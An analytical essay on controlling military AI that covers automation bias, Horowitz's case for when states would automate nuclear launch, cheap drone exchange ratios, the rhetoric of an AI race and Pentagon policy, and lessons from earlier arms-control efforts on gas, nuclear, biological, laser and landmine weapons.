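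Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that keeping a human in the loop can also create a false sense of security. Horowitz cites an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it. CNAS expects that people who hand more and more tasks to AI will eventually be forced to trust it. The claim that people remain in charge is therefore more convincing for a nuclear launch, which is rare and closely guarded, than for a long list of proposed targets.

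### Limits short of a ban

Scharre considers a global ban on autonomous weapons "just not realistic". No major military power supports one. Many of its advocates come from the movement that won bans on landmines and cluster munitions in the years after the Cold War, but governments have looked at landmines differently since Russia invaded Ukraine. A ban also faces a military objection, because a swarm sent to destroy enemy radars cannot wait for an operator's approval if the enemy jams communications.

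He thinks that states might accept narrower limits, which would cost them less:

- **Nuclear weapons.** States would agree to keep people in control of their use.
- **Weapons that target people.** States would ban autonomous weapons that attack people directly, while allowing those that attack objects such as tanks, ships and radars. Scharre believes that the former are less valuable to militaries and more repugnant to the public. A soldier can climb out of a tank and run, but "can't stop being a person". He admits that jamming in Ukraine has created a military case for these weapons too.
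- **Incidents between autonomous systems.** Rivals would agree on how their drones and uncrewed boats should behave near each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for warships in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Such rules would probably not hold in wartime, but their purpose is to prevent clashes between states that don't want a war.
- **Testing.** Militaries would spread good testing practices, since accidents rarely benefit anyone.

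A 2024 commentary in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, dismisses moral objections, saying they have rarely stopped anyone from developing terrible weapons. It argues that governments are better at making rules for a weapon's use after it has spread, especially when both rivals have it. Collingridge, by contrast, thought a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads. Both views could be right, because spread makes a weapon harder to remove but gives each rival a way to punish the other's misuse. Being able to punish misuse would help two rival governments more than it would help a government facing a militia.

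There is some evidence that such limits work, but not much. Horowitz judges that the Incidents at Sea Agreement only mildly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. Such an agreement also addresses only incidents. Scharre's proposed ban on weapons that target people would do more to correct the competition, because it would limit which weapons states can field.

### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz's main argument is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to automate its nuclear forces dangerously. An automatic launch system might guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders, but a state that is already sure it can retaliate gains little from one and risks an accidental war.

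The converse follows from the same reasoning, and Horowitz accepts it. He doesn't use a formula, but a simple one makes the step clear. Let s be the probability, in a state's own estimate, that it could retaliate after a first strike. Suppose that automation would close a fraction r of the gap between s and certainty. Let V be the value of assured retaliation to the state, a the probability of an accidental launch, and C the cost of one. Automation then looks worthwhile if

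r(1 − s)V > aC

If r is one half and the expected cost of an accident, aC, is 5 percent of V, a state that is 95 percent sure of retaliating should not automate, because it would gain only 2.5 percent of V before subtracting that cost. A state that is only 40 percent sure would gain 30 percent, so it should automate. The gain equals the expected cost when a state is 90 percent sure of retaliating.

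If better software cut the expected loss from an accident to 1 percent of V, the break-even point would rise to 98 percent, and even fairly confident states would be tempted. A government must also act on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much, then too little, before their expectations match what it can do. The danger is greatest when governments are enthusiastic enough to deploy algorithms that are still unreliable.

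He names North Korea, and "even Pakistan", as states that might feel vulnerable enough to be tempted. He also cites Russia, which has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Russia fits the argument less well because, as Scharre points out, its arsenal should survive a first strike. Horowitz explains Russia's interest by suggesting that its weaker conventional forces may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He adds that autocrats may welcome automation because they fear that their soldiers would disobey an order to launch, which could apply to both Russia and North Korea.

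The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial precedent. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz stresses that there is little evidence yet about how states will use newer AI in their nuclear forces.

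AI could itself reduce a state's confidence that its forces would survive an attack, by enabling drones to track its mobile missile launchers or undersea sensors to track its submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will work soon, since launchers can move before a strike arrives and tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors. But a government that believes its forces are exposed has the same reason to automate whether or not it is right.

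This creates a problem for the limit that seems easiest to agree on, a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Horowitz recognises that states unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack may be the least willing to make that promise, so the states that do make it may mostly be those that need it least. He also mentions that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launchers might reduce the need for dangerous automation. Governments that want North Korea or Pakistan to keep people in charge of launches might then have to tolerate more secure nuclear forces there, the opposite of what they usually seek.

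## The case that there is no single threshold to cross

Some observers think that both sides are answering a badly framed question. One reason is that military AI is many technologies, so small attack drones may already be beyond correction while the authority to launch nuclear weapons is not. Another is that the threshold depends on what governments believe. Governments that think a race is unavoidable accept lower safety standards, which helps make it unavoidable.

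### Four domains, two levels

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, conclude from Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity that researchers and lawmakers should, wherever they can, replace the word "AI" with the name of the system they mean, because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. For example, an officer may too readily trust a program that recommends targets, whereas the problem with a drone that must finish its attack alone after losing its radio link is that no officer is involved.

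*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, distinguishes military uses of AI by whether they directly involve lethal force and by how much of the decision people leave to the machine. Human control matters most when a use directly involves lethal force and the machine makes much of the decision, and it may also be most fragile there.

Four domains bear most closely on the use of force. Correction means something different in each of them, and depends on different conditions:

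| Domain | Correcting an incident | Correcting the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | An operator or built-in limits break off a mistaken attack. This needs a working radio link or software that recognises its own limits. | States restrict designs, parts or uses. This needs cooperation from many governments, sellers and armed groups. |
| Targeting software | An analyst rejects a wrong target before the strike. This needs time and independent evidence. | Armed forces set testing standards and withdraw bad systems. This needs a way to trace errors to the software. |
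| Cyber operations | Defenders isolate a network and restore it. This needs early detection. | States limit who gets the most capable models, or put some targets off limits. This needs those models to stay in few hands, or a way to identify attackers. |
| Nuclear command | Officers recognise a false warning. This needs minutes that a short missile flight may not leave. | Nuclear states keep launch decisions with people. This needs confidence that each could retaliate, and some trust in the others' promises. |

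American rules for autonomous weapons work at both levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a weapon that cannot keep to its operating constraints must end the engagement or ask its operator for further input. Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy defence secretary can waive that review for an "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). These rules cover weapons, so software that only proposes targets falls largely outside them.

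The top and bottom rows of the grid may turn out to be opposites, with drones easier to correct strike by strike and nuclear weapons easier to limit by agreement, in which case averaging the two rows would misdescribe both.

This grid's rows are uses, so it largely avoids the objection in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that nobody can separate civilian from military AI. A rule that only a president may order a launch applies no matter what models civilian companies build. It is harder to decide where to stop dividing. Wood and colleagues would split the drones again, into those that guide themselves only at the end of an attack, those that act alone throughout, and swarms. They also concede that the setting usually matters more than the system in deciding whether a use is permissible. The same is true of correction, since analysts with two days to check a target can catch mistakes that they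 would miss in two minutes. But if every system in every setting has its own threshold, no evidence could count against the view that there is no single threshold, which is informative only if the rows actually differ.

### Cheap systems and the exchange ratio

Someone who watches the wrong measure may misjudge the whole competition, and *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US policymakers have done this. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to build it. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) A 2023 US executive order singled out models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export controls on similar grounds. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the new rules. In December 2025 the government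 allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials had never defined the military uses they wanted to prevent, so a security policy became a negotiation over industrial advantage.

Meanwhile, Ukraine was fielding models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither application needs anything near the computing power that the rules covered.

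Gupta and Reddie think that such systems matter because of the exchange ratio, which compares the value of what an attacker destroys with what the attack costs. They give no formula, but a simple version is

R = pV / c

where V is the value of the target, c the cost of one drone and p the chance that one drone destroys the target. Suppose that a $1,000 drone has a 10 percent chance of destroying a $4 million tank. The attacker spends $10,000 per tank on average, and R is 400. If better guidance software raises p to 40 percent, R rises to 1,600, although the drone is no more powerful than before. A defender can push p down again by jamming the radio link, but software that guides the drone through the last stretch of its flight makes jamming less useful.

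At such ratios, a poorer state facing a richer enemy has a strong reason to refuse any limit on drones. The ratio therefore affects whether states are willing to use a remedy, as well as whether one exists. The US military is adapting too. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and attributed the spread of cheap precision strikes partly to cheap computing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That figure includes drones that people steer, so it is better evidence for the effect of cheap drones than of AI.

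The argument fits cyber operations less well. Anthropic's flaw-finding model Mythos is among the most advanced, so a limit on large models could have covered it. Gupta and Reddie want governments to set limits on chips based on independent tests of what systems can do. Their argument therefore supports dividing military AI by domain, since a control on advanced chips may slow cyber operations but barely affect small drones.

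### How trouble in one domain reaches another

Separate verdicts would be misleading if a failure in an open domain spread to a guarded one. A failure can spread within hours during a crisis, but domains also affect each other in peacetime, for example by using the same models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military systems will have the same weaknesses as any other AI. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered its AI office to make the latest commercial models available within 30 days of public release and to support rapid updates at every level of the forces (Department of War, 2026).

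Suppose four military systems each have a 10 percent chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, all four fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If a flaw in a shared model accounts for half of each system's risk, they all fail together about once in 20 years, or 500 times as often. However, one repair may fix a shared flaw in all four systems. The department's memo requires modular designs that allow quick replacement of components, which would shorten the last step of the correction loop. Small drones that run their own tiny models would not be affected by either the shared flaw or its repair.

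Pressure can also spread through rules. The threat from drones led Hegseth to sign a memo in September 2026 that speeds up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ending duplicate reviews may reduce safety only slightly, but a 10-day limit is riskier if the weapon is new and its behaviour is hard to predict.

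The most important link is the effect of drones on nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia on lorries and used them to hit nuclear-capable bombers at their bases. Russia has other means of retaliation, but a state with a smaller arsenal might conclude from such an attack that its forces would not survive. By Horowitz's reasoning, that state would then be more tempted to automate its launch decisions. The spread of cheap drones would have made a rule about nuclear command harder to keep, even though nobody had relaxed it.

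Such links would bring back a single threshold only if they were strong enough for one uncorrectable domain to make the others uncorrectable too. Links can also help with correction. For example, officers can use a hotline set up for nuclear crises to stop a clash between drones.

### Talking a race into being

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, blame the way people talk about the competition. They argue that because governments have not agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable, AI companies and organisations concerned with AI safety set their own standards and justify them by citing the need to stay ahead of China.

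These standards use established terms but change their meaning. In engineering, a "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. AI companies apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine its developers' safety measures. Military officials who see a familiar term may then approve a system that nobody has properly tested for its intended job. Once armed forces field it, adversaries can exploit its errors and security holes, so a policy meant to keep the United States ahead leaves it more exposed. The prophecy becomes self-fulfilling if the government responds by hurrying even more, a step that Khlaaf and Myers West leave implicit.

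The evidence offered for this view is a contrast between Cold War limits on nuclear risk and the way militaries have recently evaluated and used AI. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, later proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. The United States developed strict limits of this kind during its arms race with the Soviet Union. By contrast, the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to determine how to evaluate generative AI, looked at models' general capabilities and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. The forces also estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, which missed children without phones.

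These examples show armed forces using poorly tested systems, but not that talk of a race caused them to. Israel was fighting a war in Gaza, not trying to keep up with China. Starr's limit was for power stations, and he observed that military organisations judge risk differently from democratic societies. If the contrast holds, it also shows that governments can keep strict standards during a real arms race, so those that lower them are making a choice.

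Documents from 2026 connect the belief to the standards more directly. The Department of War's memo calls military AI a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines had stressed oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine from April, which says rivals' advances may force the US military to adopt fully autonomous systems but also warns against relying too heavily on AI.

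It is less clear how far practice has changed. Congress's watchdog surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the 2021 guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. But some projects were at an early stage, and the figures cover only one survey, so they cannot show a decline.

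The belief that countries are in an AI race has not lowered every standard. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight and demands faster adoption, but it also requires systems to be controllable, so that people can monitor them and take corrective action. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill stresses human judgment while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

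A belief can become true even if the evidence for it comes from people acting on it. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors withdraw their money, and proving afterwards that the rumour was false does not bring the deposits back. Likewise, a military race that began with exaggerated fears is real once both sides are competing.

Whether belief can have this effect depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on what each state expects the other to do. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 4 and restraint alone 0. A state that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back can expect 3.0 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If talk of an unavoidable race lowers that estimate to 40 percent, restraint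 is worth 2.0 and racing 2.2. Both states then race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. Khlaaf and Myers West present no evidence of how China responds to American statements, so this larger self-fulfilling cycle remains a possibility.

Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. Kritski and Almeida caution that calling AI a race may increase the dangers that both sides fear, but they also credit scientists' warnings with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. Talks alone may not be enough once a race is under way, because each state can see the other racing and has little reason to believe its promises. To raise the estimate above one half again, a state would probably have to visibly give up some military advantage, such as by delaying a weapon and letting its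 rival confirm the delay.

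## How earlier arms competitions were, or were not, brought under control

Rival states have sometimes given up weapons and let each other verify it. At other times they acted too late, cheated, or kept a promise for decades and then broke it. These earlier cases show how long each step of the correction loop took and where the loop failed.

### The mobilisation plans of 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Austria-Hungary prepared to punish Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. Germany's war plan, the Schlieffen Plan, tied the timing of its mobilization closely to Russia's. German troops could assemble faster than Russian troops, so the plan sent most of the German army to defeat France before Russia was ready. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited made the plan less likely to work.

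*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debates the last week of peace. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government secretly decided on steps that would speed up a later mobilisation. The Germans found out, and on 28 July their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, warned that their position was getting worse by the day. On 29 July Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation, and at 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day, which left Bethmann less than a day to act after he recognised the danger. Germany declared war on 1 August. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, made his most serious offer of mediation on 31 July, and the historian Luigi Albertini regretted that Grey had not made it six or seven days earlier.

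Historians disagree about how much mobilisation timetables constrained leaders in 1914. A. J. P. Taylor called it a "war by timetable". Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded, but points out that leaders started negotiating only because mobilisation made war look likely. Dale Copeland thinks the order of mobilisations is a distraction, because Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement. Leaders could also overrule their generals. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* notes that the French president kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that nobody could accuse France of starting the war.

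If Taylor is right, a slower plan might have prevented the war. In Copeland's account, more time would have changed little, because a government that could have kept the peace did not want to. Trachtenberg adds that no government had thought much about what a settlement would contain, so the diplomats would have had to devise the terms as well as agree to them.

Leaders also misjudged how much time they had. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short, decisive wars, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large and growing advantage. A government that expected the attacker to win had reason to fear waiting even a few days, whether or not the delay would have lost it the war.

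### Poison gas, from 1915 to 2023

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let chlorine drift over the opposing trenches. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles that spread gas, so Germany could argue that it had broken no rule. It was clear almost immediately what harm had been done and who had done it, but states took ten years to agree on a remedy. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

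The protocol held in part. The main European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, when each expected the other to retaliate. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, who had no comparable means of retaliating. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, also banned possession and required inspections. Members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023, 108 years after the gas attacks at Ypres.

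Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons. Gas seemed more useful on the battlefield than germs, so states insisted on monitoring only for gas. Even that monitoring has limits. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Any member may demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place.

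### Nuclear weapons after Hiroshima

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several examine this failure, and one concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

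In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, the US government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Within eight months the two governments had agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and within ten they had signed a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

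The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to better communication within a year, but the competition in warheads continued for more than two decades. Most states agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the first US-Soviet treaties limiting strategic arms followed in 1972. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) was the first to abolish a whole class of missiles. By then the world's stock of warheads had peaked at about 70,000. It is now about 12,300 and rising, according to Niall Ferguson.

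Hatz reports an explanation for the delay, which is that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Fear alone had not been enough in 1946, when only one side had the weapon. Political commitment also mattered. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with preparing the way for the INF treaty, although talks held before the treaty was agreed collapsed over Reagan's planned missile defences.

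None of these agreements helped Stanislav Petrov on the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Eleven years of treaties on the number of launchers had given him no more time to decide, and the hotline played no part. He reported a malfunction before ground radar could confirm or rule out an attack, and later admitted that he had never been entirely sure. It is unclear how close the error came to causing a war, because Petrov controlled no missiles and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

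### Germs and blinding lasers

In 1972 states signed a convention banning the development and possession of biological weapons, with no inspectors to enforce it. The Soviet Union signed, then expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Outsiders got their first strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A leading scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, twenty years after the convention was signed.

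The failure was in tracing the cause, and states have not fixed it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives three reasons why decades of talks have produced no inspections: private companies are involved as well as governments, research skills have spread around the world, and the same biology is used for medicine and weapons. Trager still considers the biological weapons convention valuable, because only Syria has recently claimed to possess such weapons and scientists cannot openly admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be certain what states would have built without it.

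Blinding lasers are a rare case in which states acted before the harm was widespread. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of these weapons in 1986. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as irreversible loss of sight that is seriously disabling. The rule has held for three decades without inspections. But armies gave up little, since they kept their laser rangefinders and the "dazzlers" that blind people only temporarily, and had many other ways to disable a soldier. The ban is good evidence that states can act early, but weaker evidence that they would do so for a weapon they badly wanted.

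### Treaties that states have abandoned

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that a successful correction can be partly reversed. In 1997, 122 states signed it, and membership later reached 166. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave. These were the treaty's first withdrawals, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, and the mine-clearance charity MAG gave 10 January and 20 February 2026 as the dates for Finland and Poland. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028.

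*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) gives two reasons why these states left the treaty. First, Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which reminded neighbouring armies how useful mines are to a defender. Second, the treaty forbids members to leave while they are at war, so these states left while they still could. The drafters meant that rule to hold members to the ban when they would be most tempted to abandon it, but it gave frightened members a reason to leave early. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members rejected the suspension. Ukraine has since made and used mines, some of them 3D-printed or dropped by drones.

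The Mine Ban Treaty still binds 162 states despite withdrawals, and Lebanon joined during a conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, had the most casualties, so the total is weak evidence of the withdrawals' effect.

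The second loss was New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported. On the same day the two countries agreed to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in 2021. These contacts give them a means of correcting incidents but do not replace the treaty, which was their main limit on the competition.

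Russia had offered to observe its old bilateral limits with the United States for another year. The United States wanted China included because China's arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses because its arsenal is still much smaller than the other two.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that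 the three countries already have such a dialogue with Britain and France, which has produced no tangible results on arms control since it began in 2010.

### What the successes had in common

There are four common explanations for why some limits worked: the weapon had little military value, the rule drew a clear line, states could verify compliance, and the same event had frightened the states involved. The entries below are rough judgements.

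| Limit | Low military value | Clear line | Verification | Shared fright | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1925 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Held in Europe in the Second World War, broken against weaker enemies |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Yes | Proposed | Yes | Soviet Union refused |
| US-Russian nuclear limits, 1972–2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but fading | Lasted half a century, then lapsed |
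| Germs, 1972 | Apparently | Partly | No | No | Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Gas, 1993 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Members destroyed declared stocks, Syria cheated |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Held |
| Landmines, 1997 | Disputed | Yes | Little | No | Mostly held, five states left |

The ban on blinding lasers was easy because the weapons had low military value, but states also limited nuclear weapons for decades despite their enormous value. A weapon's value can also rise after states agree to restrict it. The 1899 Hague conference prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years, but most major powers lost interest in renewing the rule as aircraft improved. Support for the landmine ban has similarly weakened in eastern Europe as landmines have come to seem more useful.

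*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines first among the conditions for successful arms control. The landmine treaty has one of the clearest, a ban on every anti-personnel mine, but Finland still withdrew. A clear line can also be in the wrong place. The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas, but Germany released the gas at Ypres from cylinders. The paper also notes that no outside authority enforces such agreements, so states depend on reciprocity. Russia never joined the landmine treaty, so its neighbours had no Russian commitment to reciprocate.

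The ban on blinding lasers held without verification, and inspections did not save New START once political relations had deteriorated. Verification seems to matter most when a weapon is both valuable and easy to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear arms control agreements with verification requirements, but only two in other fields since 1945.

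The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 helped bring about the 1963 test ban, but a disaster or scare has been neither sufficient nor necessary for arms control. The bombing of Hiroshima did not lead to agreement in 1946, and states banned blinding lasers without any disaster. The 1983 scare could not influence the public because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The 1962 crisis was different because it frightened both governments at once, and neither could escape the danger by winning.

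Every success in the table had a clear line, but so did the Baruch Plan, which failed. Each of the other three factors was missing from at least one success. The two most plausible routes to control are a clear rule against something armies hardly need and a verified limit on something dangerous to both sides, though seven cases are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

### Only survivors can write this history

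A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would leave no one to record that deterrence and hotlines had failed. Suppose 1,000 worlds each go through a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and war leaves no historians. If the chance of war is one in two, about 500 worlds still have historians afterwards. If it is one in a hundred, about 990 do. In both cases, all the surviving historians write that the leaders resolved the crisis.

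Survival may still count as some evidence, since it is about twice as likely in the safer case. Philosophers disagree over whether survivors can give it even that much weight, because they could not have observed any other outcome. Either way, sixty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it appears.

The problem is less serious for gas and mobilisation, because plenty of people survived the failures of 1914 and 1915 to write about them, and the record is fairly complete. It is worst for nuclear weapons, which are also the subject of most verified agreements and the source of the lessons in all 43 works that Hatz reviews. Near misses are better evidence about nuclear weapons than the final outcome, because they show how many safeguards had already failed. But governments hide them. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba had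 tactical nuclear weapons during the missile crisis.

### Which precedents fit military AI

*The Tragedy of Productivity* rated AI as harder to control than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on all eight dimensions it compared, but different military uses of AI resemble different earlier cases. Small drones are most like landmines. They are cheap, many actors can make them, and they help a weaker defender, so most governments might join a ban while those that feel most threatened stay out. Cyber operations are closer to biological weapons, because the same research serves attack and defence and a violator can work undetected for years. Automated nuclear warning would again risk false alarms like the one Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed in 1983, possibly with no person there to question them.

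In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that a technology is harder to monitor when outsiders cannot easily tell its civilian uses from its military ones, and when it is deeply built into both sectors, because inspecting it is then likely to expose other military secrets. Both are true of large general-purpose AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that their hardware is also harder to trace than nuclear material, which gives off radiation that border detectors can pick up. Large data centres are an exception, because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. Their locations would help in monitoring the most advanced models, but not a drone's guidance chip.

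Trager doubts that the powerful states will give up autonomous weapons, which they expect to become more useful than chemical or biological weapons were. He proposes something like the nuclear bargain, in which a few states are allowed to keep the technology, and they help stop its spread and offer security guarantees to states that forgo it. This could work for large swarms, because their hardware requires the resources of a major actor, but he accepts that nobody may be able to stop simple AI from spreading in small drones.

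Nuclear history also casts doubt on Niall Ferguson's hope that China will negotiate because it is behind in AI. The Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons in 1946 and refused. China may judge its position differently, but it is unlikely to accept an agreement that preserves an American lead.

Targeting software has no close precedent. Negotiators can name gas, mines and lasers in a treaty, inspectors can find them, and victims usually know what injured them. But when software recommends the wrong house, the strike looks like any other mistaken air strike, and even the air force that carried it out may not be able to tell whether the software was to blame.

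## How far and how fast military AI is spreading

Military AI is hard to count for the same reason that a bad strike is hard to blame on software. Two drones may look the same but run different programs. A single weapon may also wait for a person's approval on one mission and act alone on the next, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*.

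A list of 26 military systems, compiled from public data from 2019 to 2024, marks 14 as deployed. Four of the 14 are American, four Russian and two Iranian, and Israel, Ukraine, Turkey and Estonia have one each. China had only demonstrated its three systems on the list. The list includes only examples, and a deployed system may still leave every decision to a person.

### Drones over Ukraine

Both armies in the Russia-Ukraine war put AI on drones largely because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. How much the pilot still decides varies widely.

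In the simplest arrangement, a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and still hit the Russian tank a person had selected. One Ukrainian guidance package takes over for the final 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds, so little can change between the pilot's decision and the strike.

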